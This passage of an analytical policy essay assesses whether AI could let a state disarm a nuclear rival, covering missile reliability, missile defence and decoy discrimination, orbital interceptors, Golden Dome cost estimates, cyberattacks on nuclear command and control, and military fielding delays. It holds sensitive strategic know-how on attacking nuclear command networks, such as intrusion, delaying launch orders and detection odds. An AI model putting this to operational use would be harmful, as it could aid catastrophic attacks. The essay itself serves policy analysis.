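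Some errors could affect the whole attack, such as a flaw in a guidance update that every missile received. For the same average failure rate, a shared error like this can make a perfect strike more likely than independent errors would. If there is a 1 percent chance that one flaw makes every weapon fail, and otherwise every weapon works, each target has a 99 percent chance of being destroyed, and the chance of destroying all of them is also 99 percent. But the attacker wouldn't know whether its errors were shared or independent, or how likely a shared flaw was.

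Testing can't settle this, because an attacker would need about 6,000 tests in a row without a failure to be 95 percent confident that a weapon works at least 99.95 percent of the time. The United States tests its Trident II submarine missile about five times a year, according to the American Physical Society's study *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025). At that rate, 6,000 tests would take 1,200 years. Even these tests wouldn't reveal a problem that appears only in war, such as a warhead failing when hundreds of others are exploding nearby.

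AI could help by searching software for shared flaws and simulating the attack millions of times, but the simulations would rest on the same intelligence and assumptions about the enemy as the attack plan. If one AI model found the launchers, planned the strike and estimated the chances of success, its mistakes would probably be correlated too. If it overlooked a kind of launcher, for example, it would also overestimate those chances.

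### The minutes before impact

These percentages apply only if the missile is still in its silo when the warhead arrives. According to the American Physical Society, an intercontinental missile would take around 40 minutes to fly from North Korea to Boston, a distance of about 11,000 kilometres. If China can get an alert to a command centre within four minutes, as the Pentagon reports, its leaders would have more than half an hour to respond to missiles launched from that distance.

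An attacker would therefore prefer to launch from submarines close to the target, which would cut the flight time to about ten minutes. Pimpale argues that this could defeat launch on warning, because leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess the situation and order a counterstrike. His estimate seems plausible for a government caught by surprise. But a government that expected an attack could shorten the process, for example by authorising commanders in advance to fire under certain conditions. Such advance authorisation would also make an accidental war more likely.

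China's desert silo fields are far inland, so submarines attacking them from close range would have to approach the Chinese coast, where they would be easiest to detect. A submarine also fires its missiles one after another, and they have different distances to travel, so the first explosions would warn the crews of silos that hadn't yet been hit. Those crews might need only a few more minutes to launch.

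AI can't make a missile arrive much sooner, because flight time depends largely on the missile's trajectory and rocket engines. Pimpale suggests keeping weapons in orbit, but the attacker would have to build and launch them first. Better software would make more difference to how long the victim has to decide. If it confirmed an attack two minutes sooner, leaders with six minutes to decide would have eight. The victim could do this with a stolen model or a somewhat worse one of its own. An attacker with better AI would probably gain more from deceiving or disabling the victim's warning system than from improving its missiles.

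More accurate warheads also give the victim a stronger reason to fire early. Once the victim has launched its missiles, the attacker has to intercept them in flight.

### Missile defence as the remedy

The United States has one system designed to protect its mainland from intercontinental missiles, called Ground-based Midcourse Defense. According to the American Physical Society, it has 40 interceptors in Alaska and four in California. Each interceptor is a rocket that releases a kill vehicle, a small craft that steers itself into a warhead above the atmosphere and destroys it by the force of the collision. The interceptors have hit their targets in 11 of 20 tests since 1999.

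Because a single interceptor is so unreliable, the operators would fire four or five at each object. If the failures are independent, four interceptors at 55 percent each give

chance of stopping one warhead = 1 − 0.45⁴ ≈ 96%

At that rate, 44 interceptors can cover 11 warheads. The chance of stopping all 11 is 0.959 to the 11th power, or about 63 percent. If the system fired five at each warhead, it could cover only eight, but the chance of stopping all eight would be about 86 percent.

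These numbers are poor for a stand-alone defence, but they would help an attacker a great deal after a nearly successful first strike. In the attack on 100 targets with a 99 percent chance of destroying each, if every surviving missile carries one warhead and no decoys, each target has about one chance in 2,400 of getting a warhead through. The defence raises the chance that none gets through from 37 percent to about 96 percent.

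The interceptors might do worse in a war than in tests. The American Physical Society says the Pentagon has consistently rated the tests as low in realism. Only two tests used targets that simulated warheads from intercontinental-range missiles. In every successful test, the organisers chose a time when the sun would light the target brightly against a dark background. They have never tested the system against several missiles at once. But the Pentagon's testing office concluded that the system, with its full set of sensors, has shown it can defend against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. The United States also plans to add 21 new interceptors, each carrying several kill vehicles, around the end of the decade.

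The independence assumption is at least as doubtful here as it was for silos. If four interceptors share a design flaw, or all four home in on the same decoy, firing four is no better than firing one. Suppose one warhead in ten is disguised so well that every interceptor sent at it misses. The chance of stopping all 11 then falls from 63 percent to about 20 percent.

The Navy's SM-3 IIA interceptors could add to the total. One destroyed an intercontinental-range target in a November 2020 test, in highly favourable conditions. The American Physical Society notes that the United States could have scores to hundreds of them on its ships, far more than the Chinese missiles likely to survive an American first strike. But they intercept warheads in space, so the same decoys would work against them.

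Defences against shorter-range missiles have a better record. In April 2024 Iran launched about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel, and about half of them failed on their own. Israel, the United States and their partners had advance warning and intercepted 60 to 80 percent of the rest. This was a success against conventional warheads, but if the warheads had been nuclear, perhaps 12 to 24 would have exploded. Intercontinental warheads are also harder to intercept because they arrive more than twice as fast.

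### Telling warheads from decoys

A missile's engines burn for three to five minutes. The missile then releases its warheads, which coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes along with used rocket parts and any decoys. Space has no air to slow light objects, so a foil balloon follows the same path as a warhead weighing hundreds of kilograms. The missile could carry many such balloons, with a warhead hidden inside one of them.

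If the defence can't tell the objects apart, it has to shoot at all of them. At four interceptors per object, a single warhead with ten convincing decoys would use up all 44. In the 100-target example, if the defence still fired four at each object, the chance that nothing gets through would fall from 96 percent to about 72 percent, because no interceptors would be left for a second surviving missile.

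The next table shows how many interceptors the United States would need for a 95 percent chance of stopping all 30 warheads, roughly the most that CSIS thinks China might have left after an American strike in the 2030s. It assumes that each interceptor fails independently of the others.

| Hit rate of each interceptor | Defence can identify the warheads | Ten convincing decoys per warhead |
|---|---|---|
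| 55% | 240 | 2,640 |
| 90% | 90 | 990 |

Identifying the warheads perfectly would save more interceptors than raising the hit rate from 55 to 90 percent. Better identification is probably the biggest contribution AI could make to missile defence. Much of the improvement would be in software, so a rival might not notice it until it was too late to respond. But even with perfect identification, the United States would need 240 interceptors of the present kind, and it has 44.

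Objects in space may differ slightly in temperature, in how strongly they reflect radar, and in how they tumble. A good model might combine these clues over many minutes to find a pattern that current software misses. The American Physical Society describes a 2012 National Academies proposal that similarly relied on combining long observation by infrared sensors and high-resolution radars. The present system lacks continuous coverage from such radars and has limited ability to combine its data. From about a minute before impact, its kill vehicles detect objects only as points of light, and they can't make out shapes until the last few seconds. AI could improve how the system combines data, but people would still have to build most of the missing sensors.

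A model would also need examples to learn from. As of 2021, no flight test of the system had included complex countermeasures, and the test decoys were deliberately much brighter or much dimmer than the warhead. A state can test some disguises, such as a balloon around the warhead, indoors, where outsiders can't watch. In 1999, American intelligence judged that Russia and China had already been working on countermeasures for decades. An attacker hunting mobile launchers also lacks examples to train a model on.

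Mistaking a real warhead for a decoy is worse than a false alarm. If the model did this with one warhead in 100, the chance of stopping all 30 warheads couldn't exceed 74 percent, however many interceptors the defence had.

AI might also save interceptors by judging whether a shot had worked. The defence could fire two interceptors, check the result, and fire two more only if the warhead had survived. It would then use about 2.4 interceptors per warhead on average instead of four, and 44 interceptors would cover about 18 warheads instead of 11. The United States has never tested this method with the system. Its experimental sensors for confirming a kill might distinguish a warhead from a light balloon, but it is less clear that they could distinguish one from part of a rocket.

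A one-megaton explosion 400 kilometres up would create a region of electrically charged gas more than 400 kilometres wide, which would block the system's main tracking radars. No software could recover the lost signals, because they would never reach the sensor. The retaliating state could cause such an explosion by setting off a warhead deliberately, or by designing its warheads to explode when an interceptor hits them.

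When the objects fall back into the atmosphere, air resistance strips away the light decoys, so the warheads can be identified without AI. But by then only about ten seconds remain. Interceptors that work this late have to be close to the target, so each site can defend only a small area, such as a city or a military base.

### Interceptors in orbit

Another solution is to hit the missile while its engines are burning, before it has released its warheads. The flame is easy to see, and one hit stops all the warheads. The interceptor has to be close enough to arrive within a few minutes. For launch sites deep inside China or Russia, it has to be in orbit. Satellites keep moving, so at any moment most of them are over the wrong part of the world.

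The American Physical Society calculated how many orbiting interceptors it would take to have one in range of each North Korean missile. The newer, solid-fuel Hwasong-18 burns for about 170 seconds, compared with 289 for the older, liquid-fuel Hwasong-15, so interceptors have less time to reach it.

| Missiles launched together | Interceptors, fired with no time to decide | Interceptors, with 30 seconds to decide |
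|---|---|---|
| 1 Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 |
| 10 Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| 1 Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| 10 Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

Based on the right-hand columns, AI could also shrink a constellation for stopping ten solid-fuel missiles by 20,000 interceptors if it could decide almost instantly whether to fire. The government would then have to let the software fire at anything it classified as a nuclear missile, with no human check. If the software mistook a satellite launch for an attack, the interceptors would come down over China or Russia.

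The number of missiles launched at the same time matters more than the total. Other satellites fill the gaps left by used interceptors within about 200 seconds, so the defence can engage missiles one at a time if their launches are farther apart than this. A state that has just suffered a first strike might be unable to coordinate its launches. If its surviving crews fired as orders reached them, a constellation of 1,600 interceptors might be able to engage each missile in turn, though it would lose some interceptors with every shot. The crews could overwhelm the constellation by all firing at a fixed time after losing contact, a plan that is easy to agree on in advance and needs no AI.

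President Trump's planned Golden Dome includes interceptors of this kind. His January 2025 executive order called for protection against missiles from any adversary, including Russia and China. No public design exists, so the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates costs for Congress, drew up its own. Military Times' *Trump’s Golden Dome missile shield estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026) reports that the CBO's design has one layer in space and three on the ground. *Cost estimate for 'Golden Dome' missile defense system balloons to $1.2 trillion* adds that the space layer would have 7,800 satellites, enough to engage ten missiles launched at almost the same time. The CBO says that a full-scale attack by a peer adversary could overwhelm the system, and that engaging a missile doesn't mean defeating it.

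Cost estimates vary widely because they cover different things. *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome* (Wilkins, 2026) reports the highest in the table, from the American Enterprise Institute. The institute also estimated that a space layer with a nearly 100 percent success rate might need 85,400 interceptors and cost $6 trillion by itself.

| Estimate | Cost | What it covers |
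|---|---|---|
| White House, May 2025 | $175 billion | The shield as first announced |
| Golden Dome's director, 2026 | $185 billion | Spending through 2035 |
| CBO, May 2026 | $1.2 trillion | The CBO's own design, built and run for 20 years |
| American Enterprise Institute | $3.6 trillion | 20 years, before expected inflation |

The space layer accounts for about 70 percent of the CBO's trillion-dollar estimate of acquisition costs, or roughly $90 million for each of the 7,800 satellites. Pimpale expects AI to make interceptors so cheap that a superpower could afford about 100,000 of them in orbit. By the American Physical Society's figures, this would be enough to intercept roughly 60 solid-fuel missiles launched together from one region, or fewer than 30 if people had half a minute to decide whether to fire. That could be a serious defence against a few dozen missiles that survived a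 first strike, but it would fail against an arsenal that had mostly escaped.

The actual programme is far more modest. General Michael Guetlein, who runs it, has said that the first phase will rely largely on equipment the military already owns. According to El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028*, this phase would defend against a limited attack by a country such as North Korea or a "decapitation" strike on US leaders. Lasers and new sensors would come later. MeriTalk's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years* reports that Guetlein has also told lawmakers the space-based interceptors won't go into production if they prove unaffordable. Novelly's *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility* (2026) reports that senior senators were still questioning the programme's cost and effectiveness in October 2026.

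War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* argues that there is no prospect of a defence against a major Russian or Chinese attack for the foreseeable future. It notes that some experts would like to defend against smaller threats, including "ragged retaliation", the attack by whatever survives a first strike. But even one Russian submarine could launch 16 missiles carrying about 100 warheads, and the 44 existing interceptors could cover only 11 warheads at four interceptors each.

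### Delivery without ballistic missiles

A defence against ballistic missiles can also leave a country open to weapons delivered in other ways. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* mentions coastal torpedoes, stealth bombers, and bombs smuggled into the country in advance. Russia has announced two nuclear-powered weapons designed to get around American defences, an underwater drone called Poseidon and a cruise missile called Burevestnik. In 2021 China reportedly tested a glide vehicle that travelled partly in orbit and could manoeuvre.

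Most of these wouldn't add much to retaliation today. An attacker would hit the bomber bases first. It would take years to build enough Poseidons and Burevestniks to make up for the loss of hundreds of missiles. Smuggling is the quickest option because it needs no new technology, but a state would have to leave a nuclear weapon in an enemy city with a few trusted people. If anyone found it in peacetime, the discovery could start the war the weapon was supposed to deter.

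Adding warheads and decoys to existing missiles looks more practical. The American Physical Society reports that the Pentagon believes China is already developing multiple warheads, decoys, jammers and manoeuvring warheads to counter missile defences. If a surviving missile carries three warheads instead of one, the defence needs three times as many interceptors, even when it can identify every decoy. This work also takes time, but China and Russia began it decades ago, before they knew whether AI would improve the defences.

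## Disabling nuclear command, control and communications

Even if nuclear missiles survive an attack, their crews usually wait for an order from national leaders before firing. If an attacker could disable nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), that order might not arrive in time.

The American system is the best documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that it consists of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that maintaining and modernising them will cost about $154 billion from 2025 to 2034.

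NC3 must ensure that nuclear weapons always fire when the leader properly orders it and never fire otherwise, and these demands conflict. In *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons* (2021), the Stanford scholar Herbert Lin sorts cyberattacks by which demand they undermine. An attacker planning a disarming first strike wants to stop the weapons from firing when ordered. Lin thinks other nuclear states face many of the same risks as the United States, but in different proportions, because their forces differ and their technology is generally less sophisticated.

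### From warning to launch

*On the Precipice* (Hays 2026) follows an American retaliation order through an imagined Russian attack. The first sign would probably come from infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a missile's engines within minutes of launch. Ground radars pick up the missile later, as it coasts. The United States wants confirmation from two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics, so that one faulty instrument can't start a war. This is partly because a training tape in 1979 and a failed computer chip in 1980 produced false warnings of a Soviet attack, and nuclear forces went on heightened alert.

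Officers then bring the leaders together in a series of conferences, first to assess the warning, then to coordinate the response, and finally to oversee the sending of the order. They have 15 to 30 minutes for all of this if the missiles come from another continent, and a few minutes if they come from a nearby submarine. The president can take part from a bunker under the White House, from Air Force One, or from an E-4B, a converted Boeing 747 that serves as a flying command post. To order a strike, the president reads out codes from a card to prove his identity and chooses from prepared options.

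The Pentagon's command centre turns the decision into an Emergency Action Message, a short encrypted order, and sends it by several routes at once. Submarines receive it while submerged, by very low frequency radio, which reaches some way into seawater. The Navy's E-6B aircraft can transmit this signal through long antennas that trail behind them. The crews check the message against sealed codes they already hold, and no one can launch alone.

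| Step | What does the work | What protects it | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the launch | Infrared satellites, ground radars | Two kinds of sensor | A few large satellites, which a former US commander called "big, fat, juicy targets" |
| Assess and consult | Command centres, secure phone lines | Spare centres inside mountains | Known locations, many near Washington and Colorado Springs |
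| Decide | The president and advisers | Flying command posts | Very little time |
| Send the order | Cables, radio, satellites, aircraft | Several routes on different frequencies | Aircraft need runways and refuelling |
| Carry it out | Missile, bomber and submarine crews | Sealed codes, two-person rules | Submarines are hard to reach |

On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Lalwani said that some command bunkers lie about 700 metres down, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. Better AI wouldn't change that, because the hard part is destroying such a bunker rather than finding it. Command aircraft rely on movement for protection. If the control centres on the ground stop working, a crew aboard an E-6B can launch the land-based missiles.

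Sending a launch order by several routes protects it even if each route is fairly weak. If an attacker has a 90 percent chance of blocking each of five routes, independently of the others, the chance of blocking all five is 0.9^5, or about 59 percent. To raise that to 95 percent, the attacker would need about a 99 percent chance on every route. Duplication protects much less if the routes share a component, because one flaw could then affect all of them. Outsiders can't tell how much the American routes share, and an attacker would have to find out.

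Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, describe the American system as a patchwork built up over decades, from simple phone lines to highly classified links. Hays notes that many core systems still use old or analogue technology, which reduces their exposure to some modern kinds of cyberattack. The risk rises where old equipment connects to new digital components, and the United States is now replacing much of the old equipment. New communications satellites are due by the 2030s and new flying command posts in the middle or late 2030s. Lin says the existing system hasn't failed catastrophically since 1985. Because a modernised system would have no such record, he recommends running both side by side until the new one has proved reliable. If the Pentagon doesn't, the American system could become easier to hack in the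 same years that AI gets better at hacking.

### What a delay is worth

An attacker wouldn't have to disable the whole network. Winter-Levy suggests that even delaying the target's response might help by allowing more time for the rest of the attack, such as the hunt for submarines and mobile launchers.

Most of the categories of weakness Lin describes could cause delays. An attack might cut a communications link, make it slower for officers to prove who they are, alter an order so that the crew rejects it, or lead people to question a valid order. It might also corrupt planners' databases, and their backups too if the damage went unnoticed for long enough. Cortino and Murphy add that AI could disrupt sensor data and so confuse the people assessing an attack. Officers who distrust their screens will check again, which takes time.

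How much the delay helps an attacker depends on which weapons it is trying to destroy before launch. Against silos, a few minutes could be decisive if the warheads come from a nearby submarine. If leaders have six or seven minutes between the alert and the first explosion, a five-minute delay leaves them one or two. The same delay matters far less if the warheads take half an hour or more to arrive.

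Mobile launchers in their garrisons are similarly exposed. Suppose a missile takes ten minutes to arrive, the alert reaches the crews after four, and the trucks leave at once at 40 km/h. They will be 4 km away when the warhead lands, outside the radius of about 2.9 km within which Li Bin assumed a 100-kiloton warhead would destroy a launcher. Delay the alert by two minutes and they will have gone only 2.7 km. (Real crews would take some time to start moving, which makes this worse for them.)

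Submarines on patrol lose almost nothing if their launch orders are delayed, because they don't need to launch quickly. In Stefanick's example of ten hunters and five missile submarines, an extra day of searching gives the hunters less than a 2 percent chance of finding any particular boat, and a week gives them about 10 percent. Delaying the orders would mainly help an attacker already following the submarines.

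Delay could also stagger the launches, which would let interceptors in orbit engage the missiles a few at a time. A cyber operation could therefore make missile defence more effective even if it stopped no launches. In all these cases the attacker needs other weapons to be ready at the right moment, so a cyber capability by itself doesn't disarm an opponent.

### Why months could matter more here

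A cyber operation needs computers, people who understand the target, and access to its systems, whereas hunting submarines with drones or intercepting missiles from orbit takes a lot of new hardware. Cyber is therefore the part of a disarming strike most likely to be ready within a few months of the attacker getting the necessary AI model. Winter-Levy calls the cyber domain the most plausible way for AI to threaten NC3, and also the hardest to assess.

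Lin divides a cyberattack into two parts. The attacker first has to penetrate the system, which requires access and a vulnerability, and then needs a payload, the code that produces the effect. AI can speed up finding vulnerabilities and writing code. It helps much less with access if the network has no connection to the outside world, because the attacker would depend on insiders, suppliers or other people close to the equipment. Spies might need years to arrange such access.

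A new AI model would probably give the largest sudden gain to a state that has already collected more intelligence than it can analyze. Suppose an intelligence service has spent a decade collecting software and documents from a rival's military networks but has too few specialists to examine them all. A new model could go through the collection in weeks. A state without such a collection would still be in the early stages of gathering one after six months of exclusive access to the model.

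The risk of discovery, which accumulates over time, also favours a short lead. Suppose, for illustration, that the defender has a 5 percent chance each month of discovering an intruder in any one network. An intruder would then have only about a 9 percent chance of staying hidden in four networks for a year. If a better model let the intruder prepare everything in three months, the chance would rise to about 54 percent. AI could therefore help by shortening the time between breaking in and being ready, even if it made breaking in no easier.

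### What tests of AI hacking show

Current models are good at attacking ordinary software. Openly available ones can turn published browser fixes into working attacks, and the leading American models do this considerably better. In September 2026 OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber risk. The designation reflects the company's judgement of general hacking ability and isn't evidence that Astra could get into a nuclear command network. Nobody has publicly tested whether any model could.

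The UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks come closest to testing a whole operation. They have no active defenders, but their other differences from NC3 matter more. The model starts with a connection to the network. It can usually recognise what it finds there, because commercial software is common in its training data, while decades-old military radio terminals probably aren't. If an attempt fails, the testers can start another.

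A failed attempt on a real nuclear network might put the target permanently on alert, and an attacker would probably have to succeed in several places at once. A model that succeeds against each of four networks 80 percent of the time, which would be an excellent test result, succeeds against all four only 41 percent of the time. Tests also tend to measure whether a model can get into a network, while a disarming strike would require it to get in, stay there unnoticed, and produce a particular effect at a particular minute.

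But secret and unusual systems aren't necessarily well protected. According to Lin, Pentagon testers broke into American weapon systems using simple tools. They gained initial access to one system in an hour and full control in a day. In other tests, they got in using default passwords, watched operators' screens in real time, and downloaded 100 gigabytes of data. One team displayed a message telling users to insert two quarters to continue. Sometimes the defenders detected the testers and did nothing. Programme officials said their systems were secure and dismissed some of the results as unrealistic.

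These were weapon systems, and NC3 may be better defended. Still, the list gives good reason to doubt that obscurity alone would keep out a capable model. In some of the tests, though, security measures stopped remote users but not insiders or people near the equipment. If that is typical, an attacker's main obstacle is access, and a better model would do less to overcome it than test scores suggest.

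The Congressional Research Service reports that American law requires the Pentagon to assess the cyber resilience of NC3 every year, and that Congress also ordered an independent review of whether cyberattacks could lead to unauthorised or accidental nuclear use. A review with access to the real systems is much better evidence than any model's score on a test network. But assessors can only report the weaknesses they find, and Lin considers security very uneven across the American nuclear enterprise.

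### Hidden access and no rehearsal

An attacker can't test the operation on the real network, because the test might look like the start of a first strike. Winter-Levy says the attacker would have to practise on a virtual or physical copy instead, and the copy would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a very secret system.

The most dangerous gaps in an attacker's simulated copy of a command system would be components the attacker didn't know existed. Hays notes that very little public information exists about American mobile ground command posts. If the attacker's spies had missed a few of these vehicles, or an old radio link kept as a spare, the copy wouldn't include them, and an attack that worked in every simulation could fail in practice. AI could help build a more detailed copy and guess at some of the missing parts, but the attacker would have no safe way to check the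 guesses.

Lin recommends that the United States identify the minimum set of functions NC3 must perform and build an independent backup for them. An attacker that knew the backup existed, but not how it worked, would have little reason to trust its preparations.

Attackers must also keep their access, which they can lose through routine maintenance or if the target discovers the intrusion. Lin describes a crisis in which the United States discovers Russian or Chinese hackers inside its NC3. The hackers may only want reassurance that the United States isn't preparing a nuclear attack. But spying and sabotage use the same access and vulnerabilities, and the victim can't know the intruder's purpose until the payload runs. A worried government would probably assume the hackers intended sabotage.

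A country could mistake an attack on its conventional forces for one on its nuclear forces. According to Hays, the satellites that would carry American nuclear orders are used mostly for conventional communications. A rival might therefore attack them to win a conventional war, without planning to use nuclear weapons. Cortino and Murphy write that a third party could also stage such an attack and make it look like the rival's work. American defence officials have said that attacking nuclear command, control and communications would be highly escalatory, and under Russia's published nuclear policy some attacks of this kind are already possible grounds for nuclear use.

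Being discovered could be disastrous for an attacker preparing a first strike, even if it didn't start a war. The target would send its missile trucks out of their garrisons and its submarines to sea, and the attacker would lose the surprise the rest of its plan depended on.

An attacker that can disable an adversary's nuclear command systems can't easily use that ability as a threat, because the adversary would fix the flaw once it knew about it. The political scientists Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay argued in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2017) that this makes nuclear and cyber weapons a dangerous combination. Nuclear weapons deter because everyone knows about them, while cyber weapons usually have to stay secret to work. In a crisis, one side might then stand firm because it believed its deterrent still worked, while the other pressed on because it knew the deterrent was compromised.

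### Retaliation without an order

Some states have prepared for the loss of their leaders or communications. Each British missile submarine carries a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister. If the captain concludes that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country, he opens the letter, which may tell him to retaliate. Cutting British communications therefore wouldn't reliably prevent retaliation, and could help cause it if the captain took the silence as a sign that Britain had been destroyed. Hays has found no public evidence that American submarines carry anything similar.

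The Soviet Union had a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which Winter-Levy says was meant to retaliate automatically if it judged that the national leadership had been destroyed. An attacker considering a strike on Russian command networks would need to know whether the system still works, what sets it off, and whether the planned cyber operation would disable or activate it. A mistake about any of these could be fatal, and Russia has strong reasons to keep the answers secret.

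The United States took a less drastic approach during the Cold War. From the early 1960s it had a missile that could broadcast launch orders if its leaders lost every other means of sending them. Today, if the command centres on the ground fail, a senior officer aboard a command aircraft can direct nuclear operations under classified procedures. Somebody must still give an order, but these arrangements depend less on the survival of any particular person or building.

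A letter telling a captain what to do if he is cut off from headquarters is among the cheapest countermeasures, since it requires no satellites or new missiles. A prime minister can write one in an afternoon, so a state that suddenly feared for its command network could restore some of its deterrent very quickly, even without a good AI model. However, the captain needs weapons that he can fire without receiving a code from headquarters. Most American nuclear weapons have electronic locks, and any state with similar ones would have to hand out the codes in advance. This would increase the risk of mistaken use, because an officer cut off by a technical fault might act on the authority he had been given. China would also have to change how it deploys its weapons, because it stores most of its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime.

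### Repairing one's own systems first

The first state to have a powerful model can use it to look for flaws in its own networks before anyone else can use a similar model to attack them. This could be the best reason to care about when a rival steals the model's weights, because an earlier theft leaves less time for the search. After a roundtable in February 2026, the Federation of American Scientists listed searching for cyber vulnerabilities among the lower-risk uses of AI in nuclear systems.

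Suppose the leading state gets the model and needs 12 months to find and repair the serious flaws in its NC3, while its rival needs three months to turn a comparable model into a working attack. The three-month estimate is optimistic for the reasons above.

| How the rival gets a comparable model | Rival has it | Rival's attack works | Leader exposed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steals it early | month 4 | month 7 | 5 months |
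| Develops its own | month 7 | month 10 | 2 months |
| Steals it late | month 9 | month 12 | 0 months |

The last row applies only if the rival can't develop its own model before month 9. If the rival can do so in month 7, perfect security shortens the leader's exposure from five months to two. This modest gain depends entirely on the leader using the time to repair its own networks. If the leader spends the year attacking its rival's networks instead, delaying the theft only postpones the danger.

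The rival can also use its copy to make repairs, and in some respects its job is easier because it has the source code and manuals, can test repairs on the real equipment, and doesn't have to hide. Lin nevertheless thinks attackers have the advantage in most situations before a war begins, partly because a defender has to deal with many flaws while an attacker may need only a few. Winter-Levy leaves open whether AI will favour attackers or defenders. Neither view settles who has the advantage in NC3, where the attacker needs flaws in several independent systems at once.

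Repairs also take time after the flaws are found. NC3 equipment must be formally certified to work exactly as intended, even under attack. Suppose an unaided state needs nine months to find its flaws, a state with the stolen model needs one, and both need three more months to certify and install the repairs. The model then cuts adaptation time from 12 months to four. If certification and installation took nine months, the model would cut the total only from 18 months to ten. An even better model might save a few more weeks, but most of the remaining time would go to testing and installation.

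A threatened state can also work around a flaw without finding it. It can disconnect a suspect system, move important messages to an older one, or give its crews standing instructions in case they lose contact. Lin advises operators to behave as if an adversary had already compromised their networks. A government that took this advice could limit the damage from an attack it didn't understand. But these measures are burdensome, so most governments would adopt them only if they suspected an intrusion, and a well-hidden one would give them no reason for suspicion.

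## How long it takes to turn a model into a fielded capability

Even if an AI model finds a flaw in a command network in an afternoon, engineers may need months to test and install the repair. An attacker faces similar delays, and most routes to a disarming strike also require it to build something. The time needed to build it largely determines whether an exclusive lead of a few months can matter.

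### The argument that deployment is too slow

Photographing a valley, following a submarine or stopping a warhead takes sensors and interceptors as well as a model. Someone has to design this hardware, then build, launch and test it. The armed forces have to train crews, write procedures and convince political leaders that the system works well enough to risk a nuclear war. Most of these steps can't start until the one before is finished, and a more capable designer doesn't make a rocket launch or a training course much shorter.

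Suppose it takes five years to turn a model into a fielded capability. A rival that steals the model six months after the leader builds it still has four and a half years to respond, and one that steals it after a year has four. For much of that time, the rival can watch the leader's rocket launches. Sceptics say that either delay leaves the rival plenty of time to respond.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University make this argument more generally in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay that compares AI to electricity. They argue that AI's benefits and risks arrive when people deploy it, and that training a better model is only the first of many steps. Developers have to turn the model's abilities into products, users have to learn to work with them, and organisations and laws have to change. In a presentation of the essay, Narayanan said AI's transformative effects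 would unfold "over decades".

They don't expect AI progress to stall, but they think its effects will be slow even if the models improve quickly, because many of the limits lie outside the AI system and redesigning it can't remove them. They think the same is true of AI that improves itself. Their example of an institution that adapts slowly is air traffic control, which still uses mid-20th-century technology even though the drawbacks are obvious.

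The hunt for mobile launchers would go through the same stages. A model that can recognise a launcher in a radar image first has to be built into a tool that intelligence analysts can run on secret images. Next, the analysts need to learn when it makes mistakes. Commanders then have to change how they pass targets to missile crews, and a president has to believe the output.

But it isn't clear how far the essay applies to weapons. In a later article for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that their argument about slow diffusion concerns the labour market, and that they make a different argument about misuse. A government that owns the satellites and employs the analysts can override some of the obstacles that slow a hospital or a bank. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also disputes the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly,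 including the idea that safety worries will hold people back for decades.

Governments in an arms race would probably accept more risk than a hospital does. But a disarming strike is a special case, because one undetected mistake could lead to the destruction of several of the attacker's cities. The records of military programmes are a better guide to fielding delays than either of these general arguments.

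### What happened to recent programmes

The United States is already building satellites to track moving vehicles on the ground, which is the capability an attacker would need against dispersed missile trucks. General Guetlein, then second in command of the Space Force, hoped to have it in service in 2027 (Everstine, *U.S. Space Force, NRO To Field Space-Based GMTI In 2027*). In August 2025 another general said the first dedicated satellites would launch within a year, but Breaking Defense (2025) reported that a spokesperson then corrected the date to 2028.

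Work on satellites that track aircraft has moved much faster. The Space Force gave SpaceX a $4.16 billion contract in May 2026 and wants a working constellation by 2028, as MeriTalk's *Space Force Awards $615M for Second Round of Aircraft-Tracking Satellite Contracts* reports. The first launches took place that September, according to Defense Daily's *SB-AMTI Gets $6 Billion Less in Senate Bill Than Envisioned by DAF*.

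The programme took only four months to go from contract to orbit, but it had a head start. The Vanguard USA's *Space Force's first SB-AMTI launch* reports that demonstration satellites were already in orbit before SpaceX won the contract. The new satellites won't cover the whole globe, and their first job is to produce data for improving the software. The Space Force also chose the first launch in under 60 days, when such a choice can take a year. The official in charge credited the time saved to new contracting methods and companies that accepted shorter deadlines, and didn't mention AI.

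After satellites are built, they must be launched and checked in orbit, and both steps can run late. The Space Development Agency, which is building a military communications and missile-tracking network, planned to launch once a month for ten months from September 2025. It launched twice and then stopped to fix "a handful of things", according to Defense Daily's *Next SDA Tranche 1 Launches Likely In May Or June, Director Says*. A government shutdown had also disrupted the work, and checks on the satellites already in orbit were running about three months late. The last launch was planned for June 2026, but ExecutiveGov's *SDA Launches Fourth Tranche 1 Plane With Northrop Satellites* reports that only four of the ten had taken place by October.

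Programmes that are mostly software can also run late and over budget. In April 2026 the Space Force cancelled a new ground system for controlling GPS satellites. It was about ten years late, and its cost had risen from $3.7 billion to $6.27 billion, according to The Vanguard USA's *SDA Tranche 1 launch targets Oct. 10 as GPS moves off OCX*. A good coding model might have written much of the system sooner, but it would have helped less with proving that the new software could safely take over control of satellites used worldwide.

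Undersea drones have also been delayed. The US Navy ordered a large underwater drone called Orca from Boeing in 2019 and expected to have five by the end of 2022. The first, a test vehicle, arrived in December 2023. Orca's main job is laying mines, which is much easier than following a quiet submarine for weeks.

| American programme | Early plan | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites tracking ground vehicles | In service in 2027 | First dedicated launch due in 2028 |
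| Satellites tracking aircraft | Contract in May 2026, constellation by 2028 | First prototypes in orbit |
| Communications and missile-tracking network | Ten monthly launches from September 2025 | Four launches, 84 of 154 satellites in orbit |
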